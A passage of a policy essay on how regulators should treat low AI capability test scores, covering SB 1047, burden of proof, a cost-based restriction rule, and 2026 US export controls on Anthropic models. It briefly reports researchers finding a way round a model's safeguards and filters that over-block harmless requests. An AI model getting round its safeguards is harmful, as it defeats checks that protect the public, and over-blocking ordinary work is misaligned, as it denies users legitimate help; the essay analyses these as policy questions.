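If the latest model's measured time horizon is 10 hours and doubles every six months, the evaluator would expect it to reach a threshold of 160 hours in 24 months. But if the true horizon is 40 hours and doubles every three months, only six months are left. A safety margin of four corrects the starting point but not the doubling time, so the evaluator would still expect to have 12 months.

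Shared errors can also make progress look faster than it is. If evaluators have become better at elicitation, some of the measured improvement comes from their scaffolds and prompts, not from the models. A forecast that extends that trend already includes further gains from scaffolds, so adding a margin for future scaffolds counts some of those gains twice.

Evaluators can find out which problem they have by retesting older models with current methods. If old and new models gain by the same factor, the doubling time was right, but if the new ones gain more, progress has been faster than the trend suggested. AISI's finding that extra tokens rarely changed results until late 2025 suggests that newer models gain more, at least for hacking. AISI calculated its 4.7-month doubling time with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, so the true figure may well be shorter. To recalculate it with 50 million, AISI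 would first need longer tasks that the best models still fail.

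## Restricting a model when tests leave doubt

Trends, effort norms and paid red teams can reduce the doubt about a low score, but some usually remains. Somebody then has to decide whether to restrict the model, and critics of discounting worry that this decision will be arbitrary. An official who dislikes one company could call its low scores unconvincing but accept equally weak evidence from a rival.

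A restriction is arbitrary in this sense if the regulator could have made the opposite decision on the same evidence without breaking any rule. Discounting weak scores doesn't have to lead to arbitrary restrictions. For example, a regulator could assume that a certain test misses half of all capable models, and restrict every model that still has more than a 5% chance of being dangerous after the test. Developers may think this too strict, but they can predict the regulator's decisions and try to show that the test misses fewer models than assumed. The critics' worry is justified when nobody has settled how much remaining doubt is too much, though the lack of a set limit also benefits developers that want to release a model on weak evidence.

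### SB 1047's exemption for developers

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others with similar performance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes the version of 20 March, which let a developer avoid many of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination". The developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one.

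A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had modified the model. Developers would have had to leave a reasonable safety margin and allow for changes made after training, which in effect meant discounting their own low scores.

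A developer had to decide whether it could make the determination before it started training. There was no model to test yet, so it would have needed an argument from earlier models, much like a trend-based bound. Without one, it could still train the model if it protected the model from theft, could shut it down completely, and followed a written safety protocol. It then had to test the finished model and might qualify at that point. The bill prohibited training or release only if an "unreasonable risk" of one of the disasters remained. A developer that cleared a dangerous model in good faith could stay within the law by promptly reporting the error and taking the model out of operation.

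The April amended text of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" but kept the words "reasonably exclude the possibility".

Opponents argued that no developer could meet this standard. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said the exemption would force developers "to guarantee that their models cannot be misused" before training any, and called this "an unreasonable and impractical standard" for a general-purpose technology.

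"Guarantee" overstates what the bill required, which was to reasonably exclude a possibility, and that is less than ruling it out. A developer that failed to do so faced extra duties rather than an automatic ban. But the coalition had reason to worry that the bill would gradually phase out open-weight models near the frontier. Once anyone can download a model and train it further, its developer has to answer for whatever any later user elicits from it. The bill also put no number on "reasonably", so a developer with a 3% doubt about its model could not have known whether that was low enough to qualify.

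### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The legislature later changed the standard to "reasonable assurance", but the objection continued. Researchers at Caltech who opposed the bill called the required confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agreed that nobody could certify every possible use of a model as safe, partly because the abilities of leading models are hard to elicit fully. But the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

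Brookings thought this misreading probably helped remove the "reasonable assurance" standard. A California State Assembly committee proposed eliminating the limited duty exemption and requiring outside audits from 2028. The final version required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks. Brookings expected this to make safety work less rigorous but provide more legal certainty, because courts have hundreds of years of precedent on reasonable care and far less on reasonable assurance.

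Another late change, which mattered more for weak test scores, allowed California's attorney general to sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened. A court would therefore have considered whether a developer's elicitation was good enough mainly in cases where something had gone badly wrong. By then it is easiest to see that a low score was misleading, but too late to use the score to decide whether to release the model.

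Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he criticised the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, saying it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Both objections concern which systems the bill covered, and they would apply even if developers could prove conclusively that a model lacked a capability. Wiener replied, in a statement published by the California State Senate, that the veto left the companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

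California passed a weaker law, SB 53, the following year. Its supporters dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law lets the state fine developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks, so each developer largely decides for itself how much doubt is acceptable.

### Who has to prove what

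The dispute over SB 1047 was partly about the burden of proof, which determines what happens to a model when a test is inconclusive. The model is restricted if the developer bears the burden and released if the government does.

Barnett and Thiergart want each developer to publish the assumptions behind its evaluations and justify them to independent experts. For an existing model, the assumptions are that the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. In their view, development should stop unless the experts judge that these assumptions hold "with very high probability".

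Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify a claim that its tests bring out as much ability as human misusers could, if it gives evaluators much more access than the public gets. Evaluators might have a version without safety training and permission to train it further, while the public has only monitored access. But for harm that a model might cause autonomously, evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that evaluators have done so. They also know of no method for predicting how far ahead of a dangerous ability its warning sign will appear. Under their rule, the developer of an advanced model would therefore probably have to stop now, however low the model's scores.

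The critics who call such standards impossible to meet therefore agree with Barnett and Thiergart that nobody can currently provide the justification. They disagree about whether ignorance is a good enough reason to stop. Barnett and Thiergart worry more about releasing or building something catastrophic, while the coalition against SB 1047 worried more about losing AI's benefits for medicine, science and the economy.

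Drug regulators are sometimes too cautious and sometimes too lenient. Critics have attacked the US Food and Drug Administration for approving a Covid vaccine later than Britain did, and also for approving an Alzheimer's drug on thin evidence. Unlike American drug law, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, American free speech law generally requires a government that demands a licence for speech to justify each refusal, follow clear standards, decide promptly and allow a court to review the decision. If courts treat a model's output as protected speech, they may strike down a rule that puts the whole burden on developers.

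The amount of proof required can matter more than who has to supply it. Suppose a model that scored low still has a 12% chance of being dangerous. A developer who bears the burden of proof will meet it easily if it only has to show that the model is more likely safe than not, but will fail if it has to show a 95% chance of safety. If the government instead has to show that danger is more likely than not, it can't restrict this model, or even one with a 40% chance of helping to cause mass casualties. A sensible standard has to depend on how bad the harm would be.

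It still makes sense to have developers supply most of the evidence, because they have the model, its raw reasoning and their own unpublished elicitation methods, and outsiders usually have none of these. But developers can be required to produce the evidence without being presumed guilty whenever it is incomplete.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

A simple rule from decision theory connects the standard of proof to the stakes:

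Restrict if (probability that the model is dangerous) × (harm if it is) > (cost of restriction)

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm on average, and that restricting a model would cause five, through delayed research, lost sales and security staff left without a useful tool. The cutoff is then 5 ÷ 100, or a 5% probability that the model is dangerous. In the earlier example, a low score lowered that probability from 20% to 12% on a poor test, with a 50% miss rate, and to 1.3% on a good one, with a 5% miss rate. After the poor test, the expected harm from release is 12 units, more than the five from restriction, so the regulator should restrict the model. After the good test, the expected harm from release falls to 1.3 units, and the regulator should release it.

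This rule lets a regulator discount weak scores without acting arbitrarily. Whoever made the model, the same low score leads to restriction if the test was poor and release if it was good. A developer that disagrees with the decision can dispute a specific number with evidence, for instance by running the test on reference models to measure the miss rate.

The rule can also release a model that Barnett and Thiergart would stop. Suppose that after a low score, experts give each of their three assumptions an independent 95% chance of being true. All three hold with a probability of about 86%, which is hardly "very high". If the low score rules out danger when they all hold, and the original 20% suspicion stands when any of them fails, the remaining risk is 14% of 20%, or about 3%. This is below the 5% cutoff. An unjustified assumption makes a test less reassuring, but the model may well be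 harmless anyway. (Halting all development would also cost more than restricting one release, so it would need a higher cutoff.)

### When people disagree about the numbers

Nobody can measure the harm and the cost as precisely as the example suggests, and a regulator who has already decided what to do can choose numbers to fit. Small changes in the inputs can reverse the decision:

| Harm if dangerous | Cost of restriction | Cutoff | Model with a 12% risk | Model with a 1.3% risk |
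|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% | Restrict | Release |
| 100 | 15 | 15% | Release | Release |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | Restrict | Restrict |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | Restrict | Restrict |

Not every disagreement affects the outcome, though. If one side puts the loss from restricting a model at two units and the other at ten, both would still restrict the model with a 12% risk and release the one with a 1.3% risk. Their decisions differ only when the risk is between 2% and 10%. A regulator can publish such a range before testing and reserve longer hearings for models whose risk falls inside it.

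A strict regulator can also use the rule to work out what evidence would be enough, so a developer knows what it has to achieve even when the standard is demanding. In the last row of the table, where the harm is 1,000, a developer starting from the same 20% suspicion would need a low score on a test that misses at most about 2% of capable models.

The rule fails if people treat the harm of human extinction as infinite, as some do. The cutoff is then zero, so no test can ever clear a model. The unfalsifiability objection returns, because of the harm rather than the elicitation. Infinite harm doesn't consistently favour restriction either. A restriction might also slightly raise the chance of extinction, for example by letting a more reckless developer take the lead, and the rule cannot compare two infinite losses. Regulators have to assign the harm a very large finite value and accept that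 some small risk will fall below the cutoff.

Restriction also doesn't always prevent the harm. If attackers can get similar help from another company's model, restricting this one may prevent only 40% of the harm. In that case the cutoff for restriction rises from 5% to 12.5%, so even the model with a 12% risk should not be restricted. Companies can abuse this argument, because each can point to its competitors. The best defence is to apply the same rule to every company at once.

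Neither a company nor its opponents should set the inputs alone, because the developer bears much of the cost of a restriction and other people bear most of the harm from a bad release. A legislature is better placed to decide how much mass casualties should weigh against lost economic benefits, and evaluators are better placed to estimate the miss rate.

### Restrictions short of a ban

The choice is rarely between releasing a model to everyone and keeping it from everyone. A developer can limit it to approved customers or block certain kinds of request. Suppose that limiting the model to approved customers prevents 80% of the expected harm at a cost of two units, while withholding it prevents all of the harm at a cost of five. The total expected loss from each choice is:

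| Risk that the model is dangerous | Release | Approved customers only | Withhold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, before any test | 20 | 6 | 5 | Withhold |
| 12%, after a low score on the poor test | 12 | 4.4 | 5 | Approved customers only |
| 1.3%, after a low score on the good test | 1.3 | 2.3 | 5 | Release |

With these numbers, the regulator releases models below 2.5%, withholds those above 15%, and allows limited release for those in between. Even the heavily discounted low score, which did not change the decision under a rule with only two outcomes, now moves the model from being withheld to limited release.

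A limited release also gives evaluators time to look for better evidence. If the model with a 12% risk then scores low on a second test with a 5% miss rate, and the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, the risk falls to about 0.7% and the limits can end. When the regulator imposes a restriction, it should therefore set a date for the next decision and state which result would lift the restriction. Anthropic had no such result to work towards when it kept its stricter biology safeguards in place in the "zone of ambiguity".

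Partial restrictions also have drawbacks. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some requests that were probably harmless. This made the filters more likely to catch harmful requests, but it also frustrated ordinary programmers.

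### The June 2026 export controls

Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government issued the order because Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, not because it had discounted a low score. Nobody was arguing that Mythos 5 might be better at hacking than a weak test result suggested, since Anthropic itself described the model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. The episode therefore isn't evidence that discounting leads to arbitrary restrictions, though it does show what can happen when a government restricts a model without public criteria,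 whatever its reason for doubt.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. Anthropic argued that no company can make safeguards that resist every bypass, and that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This resembles the unfalsifiability objection, because the claim that some bypass exists is as hard to refute as the claim that some elicitation would reveal the capability. A regulator that restricts models until nobody can find a bypass will therefore restrict them all.

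Under the cost rule, the government would have considered how much extra harm the reported bypass made possible. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones already on the market could produce the same results. If that is right, the bypass added very little risk, while the shutdown affected a product that the company said had reached hundreds of millions of people. A defender of the order could reply that a bypass found within days of release suggested worse ones might follow, and that a short pause was a reasonable precaution. The government may also have known something it did not share with Anthropic. Without a stated cutoff or end date, outsiders could not judge either argument.

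The order's legal basis was also unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a type of notice that lets it confidentially tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. According to the essay, answering a user's prompt probably doesn't count as exporting the model, because the user never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

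Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold. It also said the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or hostility to the company. Published criteria would help a government acting in good faith show that it would have treated any other company the same way.

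The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported technique. Fable 5 returned the next day. The new filter blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. These fit the cost rule fairly well, because the first two mostly concern the size of the harm and the last two its probability. The scale would also let governments match their response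 to the severity of the bypass. But a company whose product was recently taken off the market has an interest in a scale that rates most bypasses as minor, so a regulator would have to set its own cutoffs.

### The unpublished federal framework

Ten days before the controls, President Trump signed an order meant to give the government a more regular way to examine new models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), federal agencies were to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models crossed a threshold. Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise a mandatory licence.

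In practice, companies had reason to doubt that they were free to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. OpenAI launched it broadly in July, after the administration reportedly approved it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, had also concluded in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the voluntary scheme was really compulsory.

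The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. The order had classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Several large companies saw a draft at a meeting on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

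Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the framework in September under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The administration declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework itself, arguing that their release could seriously damage national security (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

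A government can reasonably keep its test questions secret, since published questions could end up in training data or help attackers. But it can still publish the rule it applies to the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish descriptions of their capability thresholds. A government could similarly publish the harms it is trying to prevent, the residual risk it will accept, how long a restriction can last and how a developer can appeal.

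The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model, and thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to make such restrictions temporary, require the government to disclose them, let courts review them, and perhaps give itself the power to overturn them. Court review would be particularly useful when the government has discounted a low score to justify a restriction. A judge could examine classified tests in private and ask what miss rate the government assumed, what evidence supported it, and whether the government used the same figure for other companies' models.
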